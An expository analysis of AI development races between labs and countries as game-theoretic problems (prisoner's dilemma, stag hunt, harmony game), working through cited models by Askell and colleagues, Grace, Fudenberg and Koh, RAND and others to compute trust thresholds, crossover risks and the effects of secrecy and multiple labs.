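Competition makes the problem worse only if arriving early is valuable. The first company to build a technology may patent it or keep it secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. But later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they know more about the market and the rules. Askell and colleagues cited research that found late-mover advantages are often larger, so they described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. The race does not need an end point, provided that several companies are competing to stay ahead and none has an entrenched lead.

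If being first were worth little, a careless company would gain little from its speed and a careful one would lose little by waiting. The game could then be a harmony game, in which nobody needs assurance. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some idea of how much could depend on the value of being first. In this model, three labs compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe, which has a 75% chance of happening at full speed in an illustrative scenario. Removing the contest for the prize eliminates more than nine tenths of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule on speed. The difference also has a second cause, which is that each lab bears only part of the risk it creates. When Gan averages over the order in which the model removes the two causes, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference. That average falls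 to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

Askell and colleagues also assumed, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They didn't believe this, since staff and investors often care about the effects of what a company builds. They warned that treating companies as purely profit-driven could help make them so.

They then asked why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Competition still pushes them to hurry, but these pressures limit how far they cut safety.

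### Five factors in one inequality

Askell and colleagues used a general two-by-two game in which the two companies may have different payoffs. The first payoff in each cell belongs to company 1.

| | Company 2 cooperates | Company 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 cooperates | *a*₁, *a*₂ | *b*₁, *b*₂ |
| Company 1 defects | *c*₁, *c*₂ | *d*₁, *d*₂ |

If company 1 thinks that company 2 will cooperate with probability *p*, it is rational for company 1 to cooperate when

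*pa*₁ + (1 − *p*)*b*₁ > *pc*₁ + (1 − *p*)*d*₁.

In a symmetric game, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the R, S, T and P of the first section, and rearranging the inequality gives the trust threshold. Company 2 has its own inequality, in which *q* is the chance it assigns to company 1 cooperating. The two companies can have different thresholds, and mutual cooperation is rational only if each is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

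Each of the five factors changes one term for company 1:

- **High trust** means a higher *p*, so the company is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- **Shared upside** means a higher *a*₁, the value of mutual cooperation.
- **Low exposure** means a higher *b*₁, so the company loses less if it is careful and the other isn't.
- **Low advantage** means a lower *c*₁, so the company gains less by being careless while the other is careful.
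- **Shared downside** means a lower *d*₁, so mutual carelessness is worse for the company.

With the invented payoffs from the first section (*a*₁ = 10, *b*₁ = 1, *c*₁ = 8 and *d*₁ = 5), a company that puts *p* at 60% does slightly better by defecting. At 20% the gap is wider, with an expected payoff of 2.8 from cooperating and 5.6 from defecting. For each term, the table gives the value at which cooperation becomes the better choice if the other terms stay the same.

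| Factor | Term and starting value | If *p* is 60% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* | above 66.7% | above 66.7% |
| Shared upside | *a*₁ = 10 | above 10.67 | above 24 |
| Low exposure | *b*₁ = 1 | above 2 | above 4.5 |
| Low advantage | *c*₁ = 8 | below 7.33 | below −6 |
| Shared downside | *d*₁ = 5 | below 4 | below 1.5 |

A fairly trusting company responds most to shared upside and low advantage, because it expects the other company to cooperate and those payoffs apply when it does. A suspicious company gives them little weight, so praising the benefits of cooperation will do little to persuade it, but protecting it from what it would lose by being careful alone might. If rival labs start out distrustful, low exposure and shared downside deserve attention first.

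OpenAI gave everyday examples of the factors, but in two of them companies don't need to trust their competitors. An EU directive required electronics manufacturers to switch to lead-free solder. Those that complied had little to fear from those that didn't, because the latter couldn't sell in the EU. Similarly, a company that departs from the USB standard makes a connector that won't fit most devices. AI labs faced no equivalent constraint in 2019, since customers could still use a model whose developer had skipped a safety test.

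### How trust spreads and fails

Trust and payoffs affect each other. If company 2 learns that company 1 now has less to gain from defecting, it should expect company 1 to cooperate more often, which gives company 2 more reason to cooperate too. Askell and colleagues concluded that trust can build on itself but can also break down, so they saw some value in forgiveness to keep one misunderstanding from starting a lasting cycle of distrust.

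Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found a similar pattern of reciprocity in an experiment with 338 people, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants played rival companies that chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the chance that the winner would lose everything at the end. The opponent's last move was the most robust predictor of unsafe play. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

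The result fits the idea of a spiral, but it doesn't show that labs face a stag hunt. In a single round, ignoring the final prize and risk, two unsafe players earned 2 each and two safe players only 1, so the immediate payoffs formed a deadlock. In a planned test, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%. They found the link to the opponent's behaviour in a later, exploratory analysis, and they caution against reading it as cause and effect.

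High trust doesn't always help. Askell and colleagues noted that in games like chicken it gives a company more reason to be careless.

### A definition that admits stag hunts

Whether companies have a collective action problem depends partly on the definition. The philosopher Jon Elster derived a strict definition from Thomas Schelling's work. Under it, everyone must do better if all cooperate than if nobody does, and each must do better by defecting "regardless of what others do". A prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions, but a stag hunt fails the second. Askell and colleagues loosened the second condition to "given what we expect others will do", so a stag hunt also counts if its players don't trust one another enough to cooperate.

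Under the weaker definition, the same payoffs can create a collective action problem one year and not the next. With payoffs of 10, 1, 8 and 5, two companies have this problem if each puts the other's chance of cooperating at 60%. If both estimates rise to 70%, they no longer have it, because each expects 7.3 from cooperating and 7.1 from defecting.

The change fits an argument about assurance, but Askell and colleagues didn't settle which game AI companies were in. They described a race to the bottom as leading to a single equilibrium, in which the companies destroy much or all of what they could have gained, and that sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. They also called it an open question whether a race would produce a collective action problem at all.

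They did remark that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change to payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not every change that solves a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. This is right if the two games differ only in the temptation to defect, but it isn't true of every pair. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 10, 4.5, 10.5 and 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, and each company thinks the other has a 55% chance of cooperating, adding 1 to the value of mutual cooperation makes cooperating the better choice. With the same beliefs, that addition isn't enough in a stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 1, 8 and 5, because a company that cooperates alone ends up 4 worse off than under mutual defection, instead of 0.5. A stag hunt between labs could therefore still be hard to solve if a lab that was careful alone stood to lose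 its place in the industry.

### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues recommended four strategies for companies and others who want more cooperation. One is to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that companies can safely ignore the risks, or that their interests conflict more than they do. The payoffs in the inequality are the ones a company expects, so better information can change all four without any change in the technology. Trust also rises if the companies' shared concern becomes common knowledge. Accurate information won't always help, because a company may be right to think a rival reckless. A warning that persuades only the more cautious company can also backfire, since that company will then fear a careless rival more and may still expect it to defect.

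Companies could also do joint research, for example on safety tests, datasets, or formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves. Solving a safety problem jointly makes precautions cheaper, so a careful company is less exposed and a careless one gains less of an advantage. Working together also shows each company what the others are doing, which can raise trust, and projects in areas such as health add to the shared upside. Askell and colleagues recognised that companies find it hard to separate research from product plans, and that joint work must comply with competition law.

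Their third strategy is to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny. A company could explain its release decisions, let outsiders visit its laboratory, or reward people who find faults in its systems. OpenAI was already trying a staged release of its language model GPT-2. Askell and colleagues expected openness to raise trust and to reduce both exposure and advantage. They preferred companies to take turns opening up in small steps, because no company gains much by cheating on a small step. They didn't want full openness, which could expose private data or help people misuse a system.

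Rewards for meeting high standards and penalties for missing them could move all five factors at once. Askell and colleagues listed praise and criticism, money, legal penalties, and early access to the newest computing hardware. A fine lowers the payoff from defecting whatever the other company does. In the running example, if a company is certain to be fined for defecting, a fine worth more than 0.4 is enough to make it cooperate when it puts *p* at 60%, and a fine worth more than 2.8 is enough at 20%. Above 4, the company should cooperate even if it is sure that the other won't. A large enough penalty removes the need for assurance, but someone with authority over the companies has to impose it.

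### What the two-by-two game leaves out

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that companies don't simply cooperate or defect. They can spend more or less on safety, and a company might defect unintentionally because it fails to foresee the results of spending too little. In the model, each company also understands perfectly what the other does. In practice, there may be no clear line between keeping and breaking an agreement. If two careful companies each have a 10% chance every quarter of mistaking the other for careless, they have only about a 43% chance of getting through a year without a false alarm.

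They thought that using a single-round game made them, if anything, too pessimistic about cooperation, but they noted that very rapid progress would make the real race more like a single-round game.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the choice between cooperating and defecting with a choice of speed. Two firms can each move at any speed from a complete pause to full racing, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Of racing and lasting restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only restraint when it is high, and both when it is intermediate. The intermediate case most resembles a stag hunt. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because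 a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This result supports the 2019 argument for openness, although it concerns openness about capabilities rather than safety work.

Even a clear safety standard might not be enough. In Gan's main scenario, labs race through the most dangerous period in 18 months while using 5% of their computing power for safety, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Requiring every lab to use 25% for safety lowers the risk to 53.6%. Setting the same limit for all labs on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 4.1%. These figures depend on many assumptions, but they suggest that all labs could keep up their safety work, and so meet the 2019 definition of cooperation, while still moving dangerously fast.

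The paper's largest omission is an agreement that a company persuaded by the five factors could sign. Askell and colleagues didn't specify which tests a company would have to run, what event would oblige it to slow down, who would bring the companies together, or what would happen to one that broke the agreement. The closest thing in the paper is a quotation from OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a suitable rival project that came close to advanced AI first. Askell and colleagues thought detailed long-term prescriptions were premature in 2019 and called their work the beginning of a research programme, but their questions for future research don't include how to draft an agreement or bring companies together to make one.

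The White House eventually convened the companies. On 29 September 2026, according to Gan, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord committing them to safety controls and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The audits might give each company more reason to trust the others' safety work. But the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule would, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

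## When a race between labs is a stag hunt

Whether a race between AI labs is a stag hunt depends on whether a lab would prefer to hold back if it knew its rivals would. Askell and colleagues left this question open. People who call AI development an arms race usually assume the lab would prefer to keep racing. The answer depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with the prize for winning.

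### Grace's three games

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned whether AI is an arms race. Grace compared three games in which two players each choose to build or pass. Each player has ten units of wealth, and building costs one.

In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. The builder gains 9 after the cost of building, and the other player loses 10. If both build, neither gains an advantage and each loses the 1 it spent on building. Building is better whatever the other does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

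In the suicide race, building by either player destroys everything. Both players lose 10, and a builder loses another 1 for building. Even a player who is sure that the other will build does better to pass, losing 10 instead of 11, so the race is a harmony game.

The safety-or-suicide race lies between them. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. If they survive, the rules of the arms race apply. The expected payoffs for each player are:

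- **Both pass:** nothing happens, for a payoff of 0.
- **Build alone:** the player pays 1, then has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10, for an average of −1.
- **Pass alone:** the player loses 10 either way, to the catastrophe or to the other player.
- **Both build:** each pays 1 and has an even chance of losing 10, for an average of −6.

The game is a stag hunt because each player does better by passing if the other passes (a payoff of 0 rather than −1) and by building if the other builds (−6 rather than −10).

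Only the probability of catastrophe differs between the three games. With the other numbers fixed, building is the better reply to a player who passes only if that probability is below 45%. Above 90%, passing is the better reply even to a builder. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45%, a stag hunt between 45% and 90%, and a harmony game above 90%. Grace pointed out that she had made up the numbers, and that human extinction is not only ten times as bad as the cost of some research. The percentages mean little, but in later models the games also appear in this order as the danger rises.

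### How likely a catastrophe has to be

A philosophy teacher gave a more general version in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, *D* the size of the loss if the winner loses control of it, and *k* the chance of that catastrophe. The payoffs are then:

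- R = 0, because nothing happens if neither side builds;
- T = (1 − *k*)*W* − *kD*, for building alone;
- S = −(1 − *k*)*W* − *kD*, for holding back alone;
- P = −*kD*, if both build and each has an even chance of winning.

Building against a rival that holds back is a mistake if T is below zero, which happens when

*k* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that crossover and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is 99 times *W*, a ratio the post's author found plausible. According to Grace, the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%. At 5%, the race is a stag hunt if *D* is more than 19 times *W*, and at 10%, if *D* is more than nine times *W*.

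One reader of the post objected that winning could be at least as good as the catastrophe would be bad, which would make this condition harder to meet. For somebody who hopes that AI will cure ageing, winning might mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying. The author replied that government leaders rarely think this way but that the heads of labs might. If *W* were three times *D*, the crossover would be 75%.

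The derivation assumes that both sides are equally likely to win and that losing to the other's well-controlled AI is exactly as bad as winning is good. Neither assumption affects the crossover, because neither enters the comparison between R and T, but they can matter at low risk. If *W* is 10 and *D* is 90 but losing has a payoff of −5 instead of −10, both sides prefer a joint race to a joint pause whenever the risk is below about 2.7%, so the game is a deadlock. Between about 2.7% and 10%, it is a prisoner's dilemma.

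In the model, labs also lose nothing by pausing together. A lab that had borrowed heavily to build data centres might lose money from a pause even if every rival joined it, and that loss would raise the crossover. The crossover would be lower if the labs could still win a safer version of the prize after the pause.

A further assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe, because the first superintelligence will defeat any later one or prevent its creation. The author acknowledged in the comments that dropping this assumption can produce a harmony game. Suppose instead that each side's AI has an independent chance *k* of causing the catastrophe. Joining a race then adds to the danger, and once *k* exceeds *W*/*D*, a side does better to hold back even if the other builds. With *D* at nine times *W*, the race is a stag hunt only when *k* is between 10% and about 11%, and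 a harmony game above that. Labs that thought about accidents this way would have to be convinced of the danger, but would then need little assurance from one another.

### Choosing a speed

Labs also choose how fast to go. The September 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms can change speed at any time, shows when one type of game turns into another. Speeds run from 0, a complete pause, to 1, an all-out race, and a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. The firms are in danger only while the leader is above the threshold. The risk never falls as the leader gets further ahead of it, and pausing doesn't remove the risk until the threshold has caught up.

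A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*, so when the two advance together, both firms' profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with what they call pacing, in which firms that are both at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does.

Two firms that pace instead of racing each give up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows to *g* while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because it doesn't benefit from a slower rival. In their main result, Fudenberg and Koh use these two amounts as cutoffs for the "effective hazard", a single rate that sums up the danger of racing from the threshold onwards. The last column of the table gives the simple game that each case most resembles.

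| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Closest simple game |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing | Deadlock |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | Stag hunt |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing | Harmony |

One of their examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = ½ and a discount rate of 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level at the threshold each get 0.400 per unit of initial profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. Both would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if the other is determined to race. A firm with a small lead that paces until its rival catches up, and then races again, gets 0.340, less than if it had raced throughout.

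The prospects for an agreement are worse in the low-risk case than in a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. They wouldn't sign even an enforceable agreement to pace. The public might still want one, since the model counts only the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider harm would pace more readily. The payoffs in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han have a similar cutoff. Two players who always choose safe development do better overall than two who never do only if the maximum risk is above about 13%.

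Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms give up less by slowing down when safety is advancing almost as fast as they could. If the risk above the threshold is constant, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, which puts a hazard of 0.9 well inside the range where pacing is the only equilibrium. Greater patience also favours pacing if the danger grows as the race goes on.

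Even where pacing is an equilibrium, it isn't available from every starting point. If the leading firm is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and spending too long in danger. Labs that postponed an agreement until their systems were well ahead of safety research might find that it was no longer in their interest.

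### When labs can hide what they have built

Secrecy does more harm the longer the lag between developing a capability and deploying it, because the rival first sees the capability when it is deployed. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating, by racing while the rival paces, is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it at once, 0.395 if the lag is half a unit of the model's time, and 0.410 if it is one unit. Pacing is no longer an equilibrium when the lag exceeds about 0.61 units.

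At that point both firms still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would gain by racing while the other paced. Secrecy can therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma without any change in what labs want or how dangerous the technology is. The lag stops mattering only when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, because a firm then does better to pace whatever its rival does. Since labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that they could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress.

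*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), from two months earlier, found that firms' ability to observe each other can help even more if stopping is permanent. In its model, each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, no equilibrium carries the race past the level of technology at which another step would not be worth the danger even if the rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. The bad outcome of the stag hunt disappears because a visible, permanent stop gives the rival all the assurance it needs. But if firms learn of a stop after a long enough delay, there are again equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

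Real labs are closer to the September model, in which a firm can restart whenever it likes and racing remains an equilibrium even with perfect observation. A lab can announce a pause and its rivals can verify it, but they still have to guess how long it will last.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, modelled a race between two countries that direct their companies. Each country develops AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that neglects the risks. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. The race is a prisoner's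 dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains, before the cost, by accelerating when its rival doesn't. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter. Each country expects 6 if both keep to the baseline. Accelerating alone raises this to 8, minus the cost. If *c* is 1, the country ends up with 7 and should accelerate. If *c* is 3, it ends up with 5 and should not, provided it trusts its rival to keep to the baseline. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and with these payoffs it is a stag hunt. So despite its title, the report makes the same kind of conditional claim as the LessWrong post.

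A version with many rounds gives a better argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Until AGI arrives, each country also earns a return on its progress so far. Let *c* be 3 again, and suppose that a country earns 0.5 more per round by accelerating alone than by joint restraint. If each country must commit to one pace, joint restraint is an equilibrium only if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is above one third. When the chance seems lower, the immediate returns outweigh the distant danger. Labs earn revenue from each new model, so this suggests that their race could remain a prisoner's dilemma for years and become a stag hunt only near the end, when little time is left to arrange joint restraint.

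*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make matters worse. Root found that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model included an accumulating risk to everyone's survival.

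In some models, danger restrains the players much less. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analysed a race to deploy AGI in which the prospect of a worse catastrophe deters nobody. Both players suffer the catastrophe, so its harm cancels out when a player weighs deploying against waiting. Making the catastrophe worse even enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly found that above a critical market size, firms race towards AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

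A similar cancellation occurs in the LessWrong model when the rival is going to build. The advantage of also building, P − S, is (1 − *k*)*W*, which does not depend on *D*. A lab that is certain its rival will build should therefore build too, however bad the catastrophe would be. The danger discourages a lab only to the extent that it expects its rival to wait. This means a stag hunt can produce the behaviour that Tan describes, in which every lab races towards an outcome it expects to regret.

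### Losing to a worse rival

Many advocates of racing argue that defeat would itself be a catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a lead of a few months might be permanent. Any agreement would therefore be unstable, with each side tempted to break away and afraid that the other was about to. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a country can own a bomb without firing it and can retaliate if attacked. Building AGI and "firing" it, Ash argued, are the same act, so a side that held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

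The 50% figure is right only if the catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The rest of Ash's argument is about S, the payoff to a lab that holds back alone. A lower S makes cooperation much harder, but it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the value of winning (*W*) is 10, the harm from a catastrophe (*D*) is 90, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. A lab that is sure its rival will hold back gains 10 by also holding back. If losing the race has a payoff of −10, a lab that holds back while its rival builds ends up 8 worse off than if it had built too. If losing is as bad as the catastrophe, it ends up 40 worse off. A lab that saw losing that way would need far more confidence that its rival would hold back before it did so itself.

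Aschenbrenner's argument combines two claims. If a lab would break an agreement even when it knew its rival was keeping it, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the lab would break the agreement only because it feared its rival was about to, the race is a stag hunt, and better information about the rival could save the agreement.

Grace heard a subtler version of the argument from friends. They said that even if racing probably ends in death, the rival may have worse values or be more foolish, and so much is at stake in the few good futures that it matters who controls them. She tested this with a spreadsheet model of a lab that divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the rival puts everything into capabilities and is somewhat more likely to make bad use of a victory. An uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a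 mediocre future. If the lab works only on safety, it has no chance of winning, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival.

In the model, the lab should still work only on safety, because making the likely winner half as safe as it could be is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe AI. This result depends heavily on the rival using the lab's safety research, and Grace's friends doubted that it would. Grace did not think her models were very good. She claimed that the answer depends on many uncertain quantities and often contradicts intuition.

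Others have argued that states should not race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman model a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the argument for racing, which they set out as a prisoner's dilemma. They think supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how much one side's racing encourages the other to race.

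### Labs that believe they are in different games

Labs act on the payoffs they perceive, so the fact that they are racing doesn't reveal which game they are actually in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagined cities that each struggle to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the cities' racing doesn't show that a city gains by having the biggest horse.

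Statements from lab leaders are only slightly better evidence. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well. Both answers suggest that they prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but every player in a prisoner's dilemma has that preference too. The race is a stag hunt only if they also prefer the joint pause to carrying on while everyone else stops.

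Leaders also disagree about the danger. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". A leader who put the chance at 2% would see a prisoner's dilemma unless the catastrophe was at least 49 times as bad as winning was good. People inside a company may also weigh the catastrophe against winning differently. Grace wrote in *Time* in 2023 that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might. A firm that counted only its own money could lose no more than it was worth and might gain many times as much, so its crossover would be above 50%. The public could then be in a stag hunt or a harmony game while the firms acting for it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

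Suppose that two labs agree that *W* is 10 and *D* is 90, but one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. These are the payoffs that each lab expects for itself:

| | Both hold back | Builds alone | Holds back alone | Both build | Game it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried lab (20%) | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Stag hunt |
| Confident lab (5%) | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The confident lab builds regardless of what it expects the other to do. If the worried lab knows this, it builds too, since its payoff is −18 if it builds and −26 if it pauses. Both labs would prefer a joint pause to this outcome, but the worried lab can't bring one about by promising to pause. To pause, the confident lab would need evidence that the risk is above 10%, or a penalty of more than 5 for building. With more than two labs, a single confident one with a real chance of winning can be enough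 to make the others build.

The worried lab may also wrongly assume that the confident lab shares its fears, hold back, and end up with −26. The opposite mistake is just as possible, since two labs that both put the risk at 20% will both build if each takes the other for a confident lab. Assurance would work in that case, because the two labs already want the same thing and only have to find that out. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards identically, and they list differing perceptions among the factors that could change their results.

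Labs can also agree about the average danger but disagree about whose AI is dangerous. In *Time*, Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person reasons that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. Suppose a lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if it wins and 30% if its rival does. The average is 17.5%, well above the 10% crossover. But the lab's expected payoff from building alone depends only on its own 5%, so that payoff is still 5 and the lab sees a prisoner's dilemma. The 30% it assigns to its rival lowers its expected payoff from holding back alone to −34. Both labs can hold this view of each other, although they can't both be right.

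## How confident each lab must be in the others

In a stag hunt, two labs can both race even though each prefers a joint pause to any other outcome. A lab pauses only if it thinks the probability that the other will pause is above its trust threshold. In some models of an AI race, that threshold is close to 100%.

### Thresholds for two labs

In Grace's safety-or-suicide race, passing earns a lab 1 more than building if its rival passes and 4 less if its rival builds. The trust threshold is therefore 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A lab that is 75% sure its rival will pass should build, because its expected payoff is −2.25 from building and −2.5 from passing.

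The 80% threshold can also be explained more simply. Building gives a lab an average advantage of 4 whatever the rival does, because it brings an even chance of being 10 better off in the contest that follows survival, minus the cost of 1. Building also creates an even chance of a catastrophe in which the lab loses 10, but this average loss of 5 counts against building only if the rival passes, since a rival that builds creates the danger anyway. The threshold is the average advantage divided by the average loss, or 4/5.

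The same reasoning applies to the race to superintelligence in which *W* is the value of winning, *D* the harm from a catastrophe and *k* the chance of one. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the advantage of building is (1 − *k*)*W* and the danger is *kD*, so the threshold is

*p*\* = (1 − *k*)*W* / (*kD*).

Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9.

| Risk of catastrophe | Advantage of building | Danger from building | Trust threshold |
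|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 15% | 0.85 | 1.35 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 | 44% |

The threshold falls as the risk of catastrophe rises because a lab that builds while its rival waits risks bringing the catastrophe on itself. If catastrophe is unlikely, the lab needs to be nearly certain that its rival is waiting before it gives up the prize, but if catastrophe is likely, a moderate chance is enough. A higher risk also makes the prize worth slightly less, since winning is worth nothing if the winner loses control.

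At a 10% risk, the race is only just changing from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and no realistic amount of assurance would be enough. Evidence of danger can therefore help by turning the race into a stag hunt, and further evidence then lowers the confidence each lab needs. A lab that is 50% sure its rival will hold back would build at a 15% risk but hold back at 20%, even if it had learned nothing new about the rival.

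Fear of losing, by contrast, raises the confidence a lab needs in the others. If a lab thinks that defeat would be as bad as the catastrophe, its threshold at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 80%. In the stag-hunt version of the RAND race between two countries that Abraham and colleagues modelled, a country gains 2 by accelerating, but both countries lose 3 if either accelerates, so the threshold is two thirds. Invented payoffs like these can show which way the threshold moves, but not what it is for any actual lab.

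### Races with more than two labs

Suppose a pause fails if even one lab breaks it, and a lab still needs to be 80% sure the pause will hold. With five labs, each has four rivals. If the rivals decide independently and each holds back with probability *q*, the chance that all four do is *q*⁴. For this to reach 80%, *q* has to be about 95%. A lab that was 80% sure of each rival would be only 41% sure that all four would hold back.

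The table gives the confidence a lab needs in each rival for the 80% threshold in Grace's game and for two of the thresholds in the superintelligence race. It keeps the two-lab thresholds fixed, although adding competitors would also change the payoffs.

| Confidence needed that all rivals hold back | Two labs | Three labs | Five labs | Ten labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
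| 63% | 63% | 79% | 89% | 95% |
| 44% | 44% | 67% | 82% | 91% |

van Damme and Carlsson derived a similar condition for Rousseau's hunters. In one version of their game, a hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare too tempting to ignore, and the hunt needs everybody. If staying at his post is worthwhile only when the hunt has an 80% chance of success, a 5% chance of temptation per hunter allows a party of five but not of six.

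Independence is a strong assumption for AI labs, which read the same research and answer to some of the same governments. If a lab is 80% sure that each of four rivals will cooperate, its confidence that all four will could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how their decisions are correlated. A visible accident that frightened every lab at once could therefore give each lab more confidence in a joint pause than separate assurances from the others would.

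One defector doesn't always spoil the result. It may be so far behind that it can neither win nor build anything dangerous before the others resume. If five labs could tolerate one such defector, a lab with an 80% threshold would need to be only about 79% sure of each rival, because only three of its four rivals would have to hold back. If they could tolerate two, it would need to be about 58% sure. The required confidence also falls if every lab that races adds its own risk of an accident, since a lab that holds back then makes the world somewhat safer whatever the others do. A defector close to the front could still spoil the result, and the labs most likely to break a pause may be the ones with a real chance of winning.

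### Doubts about what others believe

In these calculations, the labs know the payoffs and are unsure only of what their rivals will do. Real labs also have to estimate the risk and guess what their rivals' estimates are. Uncertainty about rivals' estimates can prevent cooperation even when every estimate is nearly correct.

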